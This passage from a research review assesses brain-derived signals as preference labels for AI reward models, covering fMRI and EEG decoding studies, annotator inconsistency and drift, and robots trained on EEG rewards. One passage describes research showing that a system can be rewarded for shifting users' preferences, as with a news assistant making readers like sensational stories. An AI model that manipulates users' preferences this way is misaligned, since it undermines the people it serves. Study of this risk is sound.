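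Webb and colleagues estimated that the measurement error, e, had a standard deviation about 4.7 times that of the choice noise, in both the prefrontal cortex and the striatum. Squaring 4.7 gives a variance ratio of 22, so measurement error made up more than 95% of the combined variance. Their model ignores the fact that two pairs that share a good also share the error in measuring it. This biases the estimate upwards, so they call it an upper bound. Allowing for measurement error also made the estimated effect of brain activity on choice about five times as large.

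People reversed their choices less often when their prefrontal responses to the two goods differed more, so the size of the difference did contain some information. This is encouraging for reward models, which need to learn which answer people prefer and how strongly they prefer it.

The table compares predictions from the prefrontal response with those from each good's price and Amazon star rating. The first column gives the share of choices in which the person picked the option the model favoured. The second gives the average probability the model assigned to the option the person picked.

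| Predictors | Favoured option chosen | Average probability of actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Brain response, corrected for measurement error | 60.3% | 57.9% |
| Price and star rating | 65.4% | 64.5% |
| All three | 71.0% | 69.6% |

Price and star ratings, which are the same for everybody, predicted individual choices better than each person's own brain response did. Adding the brain response still improved accuracy by about five points, so it probably reflected some personal taste that price and ratings did not.

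Webb and colleagues calculated these figures from the same choices they used to fit the model, although they report that the results held when they set aside half the data for testing. The improvement from 56% to 60.3% came from three people for whom the fitted relationship was negative, meaning the model predicted that they would choose the good with the smaller brain response. None of the three negative relationships was statistically distinguishable from zero, so reversing the labels for such people when they judge new options would be risky.

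The lotteries provide a check on the method because anyone who likes money should prefer an even chance of $30 to an even chance of $10, and the participants chose accordingly. Webb and colleagues averaged the brain responses to each lottery across presentations and people, then entered the averages into the corrected model. The predicted demand for the larger lotteries rose by only about 10% with prefrontal responses and 20% with striatal ones.

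The dataset cost roughly $50,000, or about $22 for each of its 2,280 pairs (190 for each of 12 people). The labels matched 56% of choices.

### How far repetition would help

A reliable label might need much more scanning. With the estimate of 4.7, the error variance is about 22 times the choice variance. If errors are independent between presentations, making the two variances equal would take 22 times as many presentations, or about 240 per good instead of 11. Scanning would then take more than 15 hours instead of 42 minutes.

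Part of the error would remain however many times people saw the goods, because e includes whatever part of D the brain response does not explain. When the response explains little of D, nearly all of D ends up in e. Responses in the visual control region did not predict choices, yet the region's estimated measurement error was 4.76, almost the same as in the value regions, because the estimate depends mainly on how consistently people chose. By the agreement formula, a reversal rate of 9.3% implies that D has a standard deviation of about 4.75 times the choice noise.

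The "measurement error" therefore includes every stable preference that the brain response does not track. Some preferences may not affect the brain locations that the researchers selected. The response may also reflect something real that does not influence the choice. For example, a person might love a DVD but not choose it because they already own it. When Levy and colleagues considered only familiar goods that the participant did not own, accuracy rose slightly, to 57% for the prefrontal cortex and 58% for the striatum. More scanning would not correct either kind of mismatch.

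The noise could also be larger than estimated. If random error with a standard deviation of 4.7 were the only problem, the brain response should have predicted about 74% of choices, not 56%. The upper bound therefore applies to the part of D that the brain response doesn't explain, not to the noise in the scans.

The calculation can also start from the observed accuracy of 56%. If that figure were due entirely to random error that more scanning would average out, reaching 74% would take about 26 times the scanning, or nearly 290 presentations of each good. Reducing the error to the size of the choice noise would take roughly 600 times the scanning. These results are sensitive to the starting accuracy. If it were 60%, reducing the error that far would take about 200 times the scanning. With either starting point, 240 presentations looks optimistic.

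The same assumptions imply that one presentation of each good would predict only about 52% of choices. If some of the error does not average out, accuracy would fall less, to between 52% and 56%.

### Choices between new options

A useful decoder must work on options that were not in its training data. To test this, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues showed people pictures of 100 snacks, three times each, in an fMRI scanner (*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, 2013). They then asked participants, without prior warning, to choose one snack from each of 50 pairs, with each snack appearing in only one pair. For each person, the researchers trained a decoder on 48 pairs and tested it on the other two, repeating this until they had tested every pair. The decoder could use any of about 45,000 locations in the brain's grey matter, but a statistical penalty made it drop most of them.

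The decoders predicted 61.3% of choices on average across 17 people. Smith and colleagues also report an average of 68.2%, but this covers only the nine people whose decoders performed significantly better than chance. The average for the other eight was 53.5%.

Chance could produce much of this split, because each decoder was tested on only 50 choices. If all 17 had a true accuracy of 61.3%, the best nine would still average about 66% and the other eight about 56%. Some of the difference may be real, since the successful decoders were more accurate when they assigned a higher probability to their prediction, and the others were not. A developer who recruits a new annotator should still expect 61% accuracy rather than 68%.

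The decoders were also overconfident. On average they assigned a probability of 72.7% to the snack they favoured.

Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues limited the decoder to the ventral striatum and vmPFC. They point out that attention and arousal also tend to rise with value, so brain areas outside the valuation system can help with prediction. This works well for predicting snack choices, but it could make a reward label less accurate, because an alarming answer may hold a reader's attention as well as a good one does.

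An earlier version of the experiment produced accuracies well above 80%, which Smith and colleagues recognised as spurious. The first ten participants had chosen from 200 pairs, so the same snacks appeared in both the training and the test choices. With 45,000 brain locations, some will by chance respond strongly only to crisps. If the training choices show that the person prefers crisps to raisins and raisins to nuts, the decoder can use such locations to identify each snack and look up its place in the order. It can then correctly predict that the person will choose crisps over nuts without having measured how much they value either. Such a decoder would fail on a new snack, and a decoder for AI outputs that worked the same way would fail on a new answer.

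In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) used pairs that were more like two answers to the same prompt. Twenty women chose between two package designs for the same snack, one of which emphasised healthiness. Activity in the best brain region predicted 61.2% of choices. But the researchers found that region by searching small spheres throughout the brain, so accuracy would probably be lower in a new test. They cite an earlier study with accuracies of 70% to 82% for decisions to buy a car, but those decisions were hypothetical, and the appeal of different cars probably varies more than the appeal of two packages of the same snack.

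### Many recordings of each person

Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, collected far more data per person, scanning 14 people on three days for more than 900 trials each. Participants first bid up to $20 for snacks, household goods and bundles of two items. In the scanner, they chose between one of these options and a fixed sum of money. The researchers trained decoders to predict each person's bids from patterns of activity in the prefrontal cortex.

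In several prefrontal areas, a decoder trained on single items could predict bids for bundles, and vice versa. This suggests that the brain represents the value of both similarly. Cross and colleagues tested each decoder on a scanning run left out of its training, which protects against learning features specific to one run. But the same 20 single items appeared in every run on a given day, and the bundles contained those items too, so the decoders may have partly relied on recognising items, the problem that Smith and colleagues had to remove. Testing on items absent from the training runs would show whether they did.

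Cross and colleagues also found that in three value regions of the brain, including the vmPFC, an extra dollar of value changed the response less for bundles than for single items. A bundle and a single item that are each worth $4 to someone may therefore evoke different responses. The researchers mixed bundle and single-item trials at random, so the brain's response must adjust within a trial and not gradually over a session.

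This would cause a systematic error in labels that compare raw responses across contexts, and averaging more scans would not remove it. If the same thing happens with text, an excellent answer to one prompt could evoke a weaker response than a mediocre answer to another. Comparing answers to the same prompt would reduce the problem, although short and long answers might still count as different contexts.

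### Single products in EEG

In *Can Brain Waves Really Tell If a Product Will Be Purchased?*, Goto, Lim and colleagues (2019) report 71% accuracy for EEG responses to single products. That figure is not the share of one person's choices that the EEG predicted, so it may not be as much better than the fMRI results as it sounds.

Goto and colleagues recorded EEG from 36 people while they looked at 12 products, 30 times each. Participants then chose between the products in every possible pair, seven times per pair. The researchers ranked the products by how often the whole group chose them and split them into six preferred and six less preferred products. They averaged each person's EEG responses to each product and compared that response, across all 36 people, with the averages for the two groups of products. A preferred product passed if its response was significantly larger than the average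 for the less preferred products and not significantly smaller than the average for the other preferred products. The reverse rule applied to less preferred products.

They ran this test in six time windows for each of the 12 products, and 51 of the 72 tests (70.8%) came out as predicted. That share ranged from 50% in the earliest window to 83% between 1.2 and 2 seconds after the picture appeared. The 72 tests are not independent, because the windows come from the same recordings of the same products. The prediction held in every window for four products and in none for the second most popular product.

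The EEG response to each product combined about 900 usable trials, roughly 25 from each of the 36 people, whereas a labeller who looks at an answer once provides one trial. Goto and colleagues acknowledge that the preferred group contained more food, so the EEG difference could partly reflect a response to food. With only 12 products, the effects of food and preference are difficult to separate. The experiment shows that group-averaged EEG is related to what a group prefers, but it doesn't show how accurately EEG can predict one person's choice between two products.

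Researchers could use the data to answer that question. They could take each person's responses to two products, predict which one that person would choose, and score the predictions against that person's seven choices. People changed their minds more than twice in only about 9% of pairs, so most pairs would have a clear preference to predict.

### When brain activity beats choices

Brain data predict better when researchers average them across people. Smith and colleagues predicted a group's average liking for new snacks more accurately than even their successful decoders predicted individual choices. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) tested whether a small group's brain activity could forecast the behaviour of a much larger population, a technique known as neuroforecasting. Their result is the strongest evidence that brain recordings might contain useful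 information that people's choices lack.

In one study, 30 people had their brains scanned while they decided whether to contribute money to 36 documentary films on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. Weeks later, 18 of the films had reached their funding targets. The participants' choices and ratings, averaged for each film, classified the outcomes with 52.9% accuracy, which was not significantly better than chance. Average activity in a few preselected brain regions achieved 59.1%, and a decoder using the whole brain achieved 67%. In a second study with 32 people and 36 projects, activity in the preselected regions achieved 61.1%, compared with 55.8% for behaviour.

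Only activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was significantly related to funding outcomes in the first study. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that this region reflects a quick emotional reaction that many people share. Later stages of a decision involve considerations that vary more between people, so the final choice may represent the public less well than the first reaction.

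For a developer who wants a single reward for all users, a brain measure that isolated the shared reaction could be more useful than the annotators' stated preferences, even if it predicted each annotator's own choices poorly.

The evidence that brain data predict better than behaviour is weak, though. With 36 projects, the difference between 59.1% and 52.9% is about two projects, as is the difference in the second study. The whole-brain result corresponds to 24 correct out of 36, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 81%.

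Simple rules do as well as the brain data. In the second study, 22 of the 36 projects failed to reach their targets, so someone who always predicted failure would also have been right 61.1% of the time. Genevsky and colleagues used 50% as the chance level, and they describe balancing the two outcomes only for their analysis of individual choices. In the first study, films succeeded 83% of the time if their appeal showed a face, 50% if it showed text and 17% if it showed a place. With 12 films of each kind, a rule that predicted success for faces and failure for places would have classified about 72% of films correctly while guessing on the text appeals. That rule relies on hindsight, but a whole-brain decoder could have learned something similar, because faces and places activate different visual areas.

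Genevsky and colleagues report that their findings held when they controlled for the type of image. Nucleus accumbens activity was also significantly related to funding in both studies when they considered the brain regions alone, so the effect may well be real. In the second study, however, a model based on participants' emotional ratings fitted the outcomes about as well as the brain model after adjusting for the number of predictors, so a questionnaire might have captured much of the same information.

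The brain data was also compared with a weak predictor. In the first study, the participants' average choices had a correlation of −0.15 with the funding outcomes, so they contained no detectable information about what the public would fund. The participants were young adults and may have had different tastes from Kickstarter's users. A developer whose annotators had this problem could recruit people who better represent the product's users, which would be much cheaper than scanning the unrepresentative group.

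In the same experiment, participants' ratings predicted their own funding decisions much better than their brain activity did. The ratings predicted 86.4% of decisions, compared with 57.8% for activity in the preselected regions and 58.7% for the whole brain. Adding the brain regions to the ratings did not improve the predictions (85.7%). The comparison somewhat favours the ratings, because participants gave them after choosing and may have adjusted them to match their choices.

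Neuroforecasting also needs many people for each score. If thirty people each watch one 16-second trial, they use eight minutes of scanner time in total. Marek and colleagues give a rate of $1,000 an hour for MRI, so this costs about $130.

### The ceiling set by stated choices

Apart from the crowdfunding forecasts, all these tests score brain data against people's stated choices, which are themselves noisy. Even a decoder that recovered a person's settled preferences perfectly would fail to match the choices that departed from those preferences. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, people reversed 9.3% of their choices, which implies that a perfect decoder would match about 93% of all choices. The brain data matched 56%, so noise in the choices explains little of the poor performance.

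The ceiling is lower for less consistent people, at about 82% for someone who repeats only 75% of their choices. For that person, a decoder that put 70% of pairs in the right order would appear to be right only 66% of the time. The consistency of annotators comparing AI outputs therefore limits how accurate a decoder can appear.

A separate choice by the same person can test whether a decoder is more accurate than a button press. If the decoder's errors are independent of the button press's errors, the more accurate one will agree with the separate choice more often. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, a second choice agreed with the first 91% of the time. A brain-derived label would have to agree with a choice more than 91% of the time to be better than a button press, but it agreed 56% of the time.

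The test can mislead when brain activity is recorded at the same time as the choice. Someone who briefly misreads an answer may show a brain response that matches the mistaken choice, and the decoder's prediction would be counted as correct for reproducing the mistake. The decoder might also detect preparation for a finger movement. Levy and colleagues and Smith and colleagues largely avoided these problems by recording brain activity before participants knew which pairs they would face. If a decoder uses activity from just before a button press, comparing its predictions with choices made on another day would be safer.

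Noise in the training choices has a different effect from noise in the test choices. Random mistakes don't change the order of the options, so a decoder with enough training data can become more accurate than the individual choices it learned from. But collecting enough data is difficult when each example requires a scan. Smith and colleagues had 48 training pairs per person.

More data will not remove a consistent bias. Smith and colleagues' participants chose the snack on the left 53% of the time, but the researchers knew which side each snack had been on, so they could keep their decoders from using this bias. A preference for long or flattering answers is harder to remove because length and flattery are part of the answer. If the test choices share the bias, learning it will raise the decoder's measured accuracy.

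Testing decoders against stated choices makes it hard to show that brain data can reveal preferences people fail to report. If a decoder correctly detected that someone preferred the answer they had rejected, the test would count this as a mistake. Researchers would need other evidence of the person's preference, such as which answer they used or which one they chose after more time to think.

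## Noise and drift in human preference labels

People seem to be less consistent when they compare AI answers than when they choose between household goods. Participants in Levy and colleagues' experiment reversed 9.3% of their choices between goods. When ten people judged the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time, according to *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Few researchers have measured this. Most preference datasets include only figures for how often different annotators agree, which are a poor guide to whether one annotator would repeat a label.

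### Agreement between annotators

Inter-annotator agreement compares the labels that different people give to the same item. Intra-annotator agreement compares one person's labels for the same item on two occasions, so it is equivalent to test-retest reliability. The two can differ widely. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, tastes differed so much that two people would agree on only about 53% of pairs, yet each person repeated 91% of their own choices. A developer who saw only the first figure would mistake consistent personal tastes for noise.

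People can also disagree because they interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could give the same labels every time they were asked and still disagree with each other.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports how often people agreed with each other in early preference datasets. Agreement was 73–77% for text summaries, the task that Stiennon and colleagues studied in 2020, and 63% for the helpfulness and harmlessness labels that Bai and colleagues collected in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported about 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers. By the agreement formula, 63% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.40, and 77% to 0.75.

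Recent agreement rates are no higher. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated music, pairs of annotators agreed on 69% of comparisons for how well the music followed the instructions and 72% for musicality. When annotators relabelled all 500 test comparisons, they matched the original labels about 75% of the time. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that panels of five people comparing the aesthetic quality of images were unanimous on 42.4% of pairs. Ignoring ties, that corresponds to roughly 70% agreement between any two members. Ratings were much less reproducible than comparisons, since five people gave an image the same score only 5.7% of the time.

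For text answers from language models, agreement on scores is lower still. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers scored answers to 30 prompts, and the correlation between two workers' scores was 0.25 to 0.35. Broukhim and colleagues had people rate pairs of answers to 100 prompts on a 100-point scale, either as text or as speech. For text, the ICC was 0.24 for a single rater and 0.74 for the average of about nine raters. By the formula, two raters with an ICC of 0.24 would put two random answers in the same order 58% of the time. The real figure is probably a little higher, because this ICC counts differences in raters' overall generosity as error, and those differences don't affect how one person ranks two answers.

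Even a reliable panel can produce poor pairwise labels. With reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.81, the text and speech panels should have agreed on about 78% of random pairs of answers if they had the same preferences, but they picked the same winner for only 53 of the 100 prompts. Part of the shortfall could arise because two answers to one prompt tend to be closer in quality than two random answers, which makes the difference between their scores less reliable. But Broukhim and colleagues found that hearing an answer instead of reading it shifted preferences by amounts that varied from prompt to prompt, so the medium changed some of the preferences themselves.

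### The same annotators, asked again

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56, less than 0.07%, that reported intra-annotator agreement, which measures how consistently the same person labels the same item more than once. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation, including a 2018 study by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues of human feedback for training a translation system by reinforcement learning. Over a quarter of the 56 did not give enough information to tell how long annotators had waited before relabelling. In most of the rest, annotators relabelled in the same session, when they might have remembered their first answer. The two papers that compared different intervals both found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

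Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. They judged whether a text was offensive, what sentiment it expressed, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a phrase referred to anything. Workers gave the same label both times in 74.2% of cases, ranging from 69.2% for sentiment to 80.5% for reference. Different workers agreed with each other 66.7% of the time. Every worker's rate of self-agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so the inconsistency did not come from just a few careless people.

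These rates would probably be higher for ordinary texts, because the researchers chose ones on which earlier annotators had disagreed. None of the tasks asked for a preference. Unlike a text's sentiment, which is at least partly a matter of fact, a preference between two drafts may be entirely a matter of taste.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected labels much closer to those that developers use. Its 87 participants compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. A model had written one answer with access to notes about the participant and the other without. Participants chose from five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten participants returned three days later and judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same side on 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first said "much better" (73.9%),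 and on 17 of the 29 where they had said "slightly better" (58.6%).

The other 24 pairs may not all have been reversals, because some participants may have switched to "about the same". In the main data, 18% of judgements were ties. If ties were as common on the repeat, only about ten pairs would be reversals, and agreement among definite choices would be about 83%. The true rate of agreement among definite choices therefore probably lies between 68% and 83%. With so few pairs, chance adds at least ten percentage points of uncertainty in each direction.

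The researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" labels because the "slightly better" ones were so inconsistent. The model predicted 72.8% of them, almost exactly the rate at which annotators reproduced such labels. A more accurate model might not score much higher when tested against single labels of this quality.

### Moral choices made repeatedly

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features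 to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

Three of the six questions had an obvious answer, and participants nearly always repeated it. On the other three, which divided participants, people gave their own more frequent answer 86–88% of the time on average. Boerstler and colleagues call this rate response stability.

A person's stability is higher than the rate at which two of their answers to the same question agree. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, but two of those ten answers drawn at random will differ 36% of the time. Allowing for the published spread between participants, two answers from one person to a divisive pair would differ about 20% of the time. The true rate may be higher, because 30 of the 82 recruits answered too few questions to be included in the analysis, and those who stayed were probably more diligent than average.

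Boerstler and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Between 8% and 20% of participants reversed their answer about whether someone should make the sacrifice.

### Close calls and stable biases

Many reversals happen because the options are nearly equal. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature, then used those weights to score the patients for that person. On the divisive pairs, people were more consistent when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Haste does not seem to cause the reversals, since people took longer over their inconsistent answers. On one pair, inconsistent answers took an average of 13.7 seconds and consistent ones took 9.1.

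*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, the more strongly some annotators preferred an answer, the more likely another annotator was to choose it too. The test covered only pairs on which those annotators agreed with each other. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of answers and found more disagreement among those who went back and forth between the two.

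Reversals of this kind are fairly harmless because the Bradley–Terry model allows for them. If a person prefers A on 75% of occasions, A's score should be 1.1 points higher, and a reward model can learn that difference from enough labels. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reasoning but object that it fails when an annotator has no preference or when the answer depends on wording. In one of their examples, a person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another annotator scored two differently worded requests for help in disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0 for harm.

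Those are extreme cases. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed only identical repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so a reversal rate cannot be estimated from them. Their comparison of differently worded requests with the same meaning is more informative. Across three pairs of such harmful requests, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

A stable bias is a more serious problem. Repeat labelling cannot detect it, and the bias can even make an annotator look more reliable. Suppose a person's judgement of a pair is the sum of the real difference in quality and random noise, each with a variance of 1. Item reliability is then 0.5, so the person repeats 67% of their labels and picks the better answer 75% of the time. If the person also has a bias towards longer or more flattering answers, with a variance of 1 and unrelated to quality, item reliability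 rises to 0.67 and repeat agreement to 73%, but the person picks the better answer only 70% of the time.

Broukhim and colleagues found that longer answers received higher ratings, and that the effect was stronger in text than in speech. A longer answer may contain more of what the reader wanted, so a developer can't tell from the labels alone how much of the effect is bias.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' inconsistency is systematically related to how harmful they consider requests. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The pattern may partly be an artefact of the scale, because somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, excluding annotators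 isn't a neutral way to remove noise, because the developer's choice of whom to exclude would affect what the reward model learns to score as harmful.

### Sources of drift

Developers cause some drift by changing the labelling guidelines. If the guidelines favour thorough answers in March and concise ones in June, an annotator who follows them correctly will reverse some labels. Developers know when they made the change, so they can measure its effect by having annotators relabel a sample of the older pairs.

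Order effects are less predictable. Broukhim and colleagues presented two answers one after the other, and raters scored the second about 2.6 points higher out of 100. But *Tracing How Annotators Think* found no tendency to choose either the first or the second answer.

Fatigue had little visible effect in the short term. Over 20 trials, which took about 26 minutes in the text condition, Broukhim and colleagues' raters became faster, but their average ratings did not drift. Paid annotators work for much longer. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that when annotators labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.98. When their labels were more than a day apart, it was 33 points lower.

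Drift may not explain the difference. Agreement of 0.98 is suspiciously high for independent judgements of sentiment, so people who labelled a tweet at the same time may have been working together. Later batches also had the longest gaps, which the paper attributes to academic pressure on the annotators, and that pressure could have made their work worse in other ways. Only repeat labels from the same person would distinguish these explanations.

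Annotators also learn from the work. After reading hundreds of answers, a person may start to notice stock phrases or invented references they once missed, which may make their later labels better than their earlier ones. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators label the same texts before and after the main job, so such changes can be measured. The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues gives some evidence that people change how they decide, and don't merely waver on close calls. Models fitted to the same person's choices in different sessions made significantly different predictions.

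The AI system can cause drift too. Suppose a news assistant shows a reader slightly more sensational stories each week, and the reader comes to like them. The reader's later labels will favour sensational stories, even though each label may accurately record what the reader wants that day. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this as a decision process in which a person's preferences can change over time and the system's actions can influence them. They show that treating preferences as fixed can reward a system for changing people in ways they may not want.

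It is hard to say whether the reader's preferences before or after the change should count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible definitions of alignment and found that each one either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes one of the cautious definitions, which requires a system's behaviour to be at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every preference the person might hold. Very few behaviours would meet that requirement. Brain recordings don't obviously solve the problem, because if the reader really enjoys sensational stories now, a good value signal will record that enjoyment as faithfully as a button press does.

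### Repeat agreement as a correlation

The table uses the agreement formula to convert the main repeat-agreement figures to correlations. It omits the sentiment and inference tasks because they had three possible labels, and the formula works only for two.

| Study | Choice | Interval | People | Same choice | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, counting ties as changes | Better of two AI answers | 3 days | 10 | 68% | 0.54 |
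| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, estimate without ties | Better of two AI answers | 3 days | 10 | about 83% | about 0.86 |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Offensive or not | 2 weeks | 16 | 74% | 0.69 |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Refers to something or not | 2 weeks | 16 | 81% | 0.82 |
| Boerstler and colleagues, divisive pairs | Which patient gets the kidney | Up to 2 weeks | 52 | about 80% | about 0.81 |

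The two correlations for Abercrombie and colleagues could be too high because the formula assumes that people use both labels about equally often. If one label dominated, much of the agreement would be due to chance. The kappas for these two tasks, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.27 and 0.22.

Comparing these correlations with the ICCs of 0.1 to 0.6 from brain studies does not show that button presses are more reliable, because nearly all of those ICCs describe how consistently a signal ranks people. None of the fMRI and EEG studies above reports how often two recordings of one person would produce the same label for the same pair. The evidence on button presses is also limited. Only one study in the table concerns AI answers, and its repeat labels come from ten people. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used preference datasets the same person rarely rates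 the same output twice.

Some researchers now repeat questions to check how consistently people answer. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), ten people chose how a robot should act in 1,800 scenarios and answered 20 of them twice without being told. The researchers gave more weight to participants with more consistent answers when scoring AI models. Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate of a person's consistency, with a standard error of about ten percentage points for someone who repeats 75% of their choices.

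A fair comparison of brain signals and button presses would have the same people judge the same pairs twice, with both measures recorded each time. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their stated preferences look more stable than they are. A brain response that depends partly on novelty may also be weaker the second time. Waiting a few weeks between sessions would reduce both problems.

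About 800 pairs of answers, each judged twice and spread over enough people, would be needed to estimate a repeat-agreement rate near 75% to within three percentage points. At a dollar per label, collecting these judgements by button press would cost $1,600. Recording the same judgements with fMRI, at 20 seconds for each answer in a pair and $1,000 an hour, would take almost 18 hours of scanning and cost about $18,000.

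## AI systems trained on brain-derived feedback

Several laboratories have used brain signals to guide AI systems without waiting for repeat recordings to show how reliable those signals are. They have trained a simulated robot arm, a driving program and a small language model, and steered image generators. Most of these systems improved, but it is less clear that the brain data was the cause, because nearly every system had another source of information about what was good, such as a reward from the task or a language model that could read the text.

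### Error signals as rewards for robots

In a 2010 study, one of the earliest that Donoso cites, Iñaki Iturrate and colleagues used EEG responses as rewards for a robot that learned by trial and error. Later systems mostly acted only when a decoder detected, with enough confidence, that the person had noticed an error. They then relabelled the movement that had caused it or sent the robot a correction.

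In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Suzie Kim, Hye-Bin Shin and Seong-Whan Lee gave a simulated robot arm a graded reward instead. The arm had to pick up a red can and put it down at a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. A decoder estimated the probability p that a two-second stretch of EEG contained an error-related potential, and the researchers converted it into a reward:

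reward from EEG = 1 − p

The training signal combined the EEG reward, scaled by an adjustable weight, with the task's own reward for success and penalty for collisions. In the last third of training, arms that had only the task's reward succeeded in none of their test attempts. Arms that also had the EEG reward succeeded in 39%, and arms with a hand-designed reward for following an ideal path succeeded in 54%. The benefit of the EEG reward grew during training, as arms that had it succeeded in only 2% of attempts in the first third and 17% in the second. Results varied widely between runs. In a further comparison of three weights for the EEG reward, the arms learned best with the largest.

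The decoder was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people and barely better than chance for a few. A policy can still learn from such a decoder because it averages over many judgements. Suppose a careful route and a careless one each take 100 moments, and a viewer would see an error in 20 moments of the careless one. A perfect yes-or-no decoder would give the careful route 100 points and the careless one 80. A decoder that is right 80% of the time would give them 80 and 68 on average. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but if the decoder's mistakes are independent, the careful route still scores higher in about 98% of comparisons. With a decoder that is right only 60% of the time, the careful route scores higher in 72% of comparisons, or about 97% if each route's score is averaged over ten runs.

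The task's own reward also helps, because it doesn't depend on the decoder. If a robot arm scores well with the decoder but never delivers the can, it gets no reward for success. A developer training a model to write essays has no second reward of this kind except other people's labels.

These methods fail if the decoder's mistakes follow a pattern. For example, a decoder that reported an error whenever the arm moved quickly would train the arm to move slowly, and averaging would strengthen that effect.

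Nobody watched the simulated arm during training. Instead, the program replayed EEG recordings from a public dataset of 12 people who had seen a real robot do unexpected things. For the recordings to provide information about the simulated arm, the program had to play an error recording when the arm did something wrong. It must therefore have used some rule to decide what counted as wrong, but Kim, Shin and Lee do not describe it. They showed that an arm can learn from judgements that a noisy decoder has partly garbled, but they did not test whether a viewer's brain would supply those judgements. They also did not train an arm on shuffled recordings or random numbers, which would have shown how much of the gain depended on the EEG.

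The researchers tested each person's recordings with a decoder trained on the other 11 people, a demanding test of transfer between people, but they did not test anyone on another day. Eye movements could have contributed to the decoder's accuracy. People move their eyes when a robot suddenly turns the wrong way, and the researchers kept frequencies between 1 and 20 hertz, a range in which blinks and eye movements produce large voltages. The robot would learn just as well from eye movements, but a developer could then record them with a camera instead of an EEG cap.

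### Blood oxygen while watching an agent fail

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Julia Santaniello and colleagues used fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen with light. They recorded from the front of the brain in 25 people while each person watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander or the bird in Flappy Bird. When people watched, a program made the agent play well and then start choosing bad actions. The researchers used classifiers to try to estimate from the recordings how well the agent was doing.

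The researchers report F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The table gives averages over the six conditions.

| Whose data the classifier was tested on | Good or bad performance | Good, bad or worst |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| People whose data it had trained on | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| A new person | 0.49 | 0.29 |
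| A new person, after calibration | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Calibration meant further training on about 20% of the new person's data. Santaniello and colleagues report gains of 17% and 41% from it, but these are relative gains, and in the simpler task the score rose only from chance to slightly above chance. An earlier paper, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025), also found that most models transferred poorly to new people and new tasks.

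Classifiers trained and tested on a single person did much better, scoring 0.79 and 0.75, but these scores may be inflated. Each condition lasted only two to five minutes, and the researchers cut the recordings into windows of about five to seven seconds that started every one or two seconds, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If they assigned windows to the training and test sets at random, a classifier could score well by matching test windows to their neighbours in the training set. The calibrated scores have the same weakness. Testing on whole episodes kept out of the training data would avoid this problem, and testing on another day, which the study did not do, would be better still.

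The labels recorded how well the agent was playing, not what the viewer thought of it. An inattentive viewer contributed the same labels as one who reacted to every crash, and some participants called the watching tasks boring. Movement could also explain the results in the conditions where people used a keyboard or game controller, since they may press harder or faster when things go wrong. The watching conditions avoid that problem. Unlike EEG, fNIRS doesn't pick up voltages from the eyes, but frowning and changes in scalp blood flow can affect it. The researchers used a probe designed to suppress such effects.

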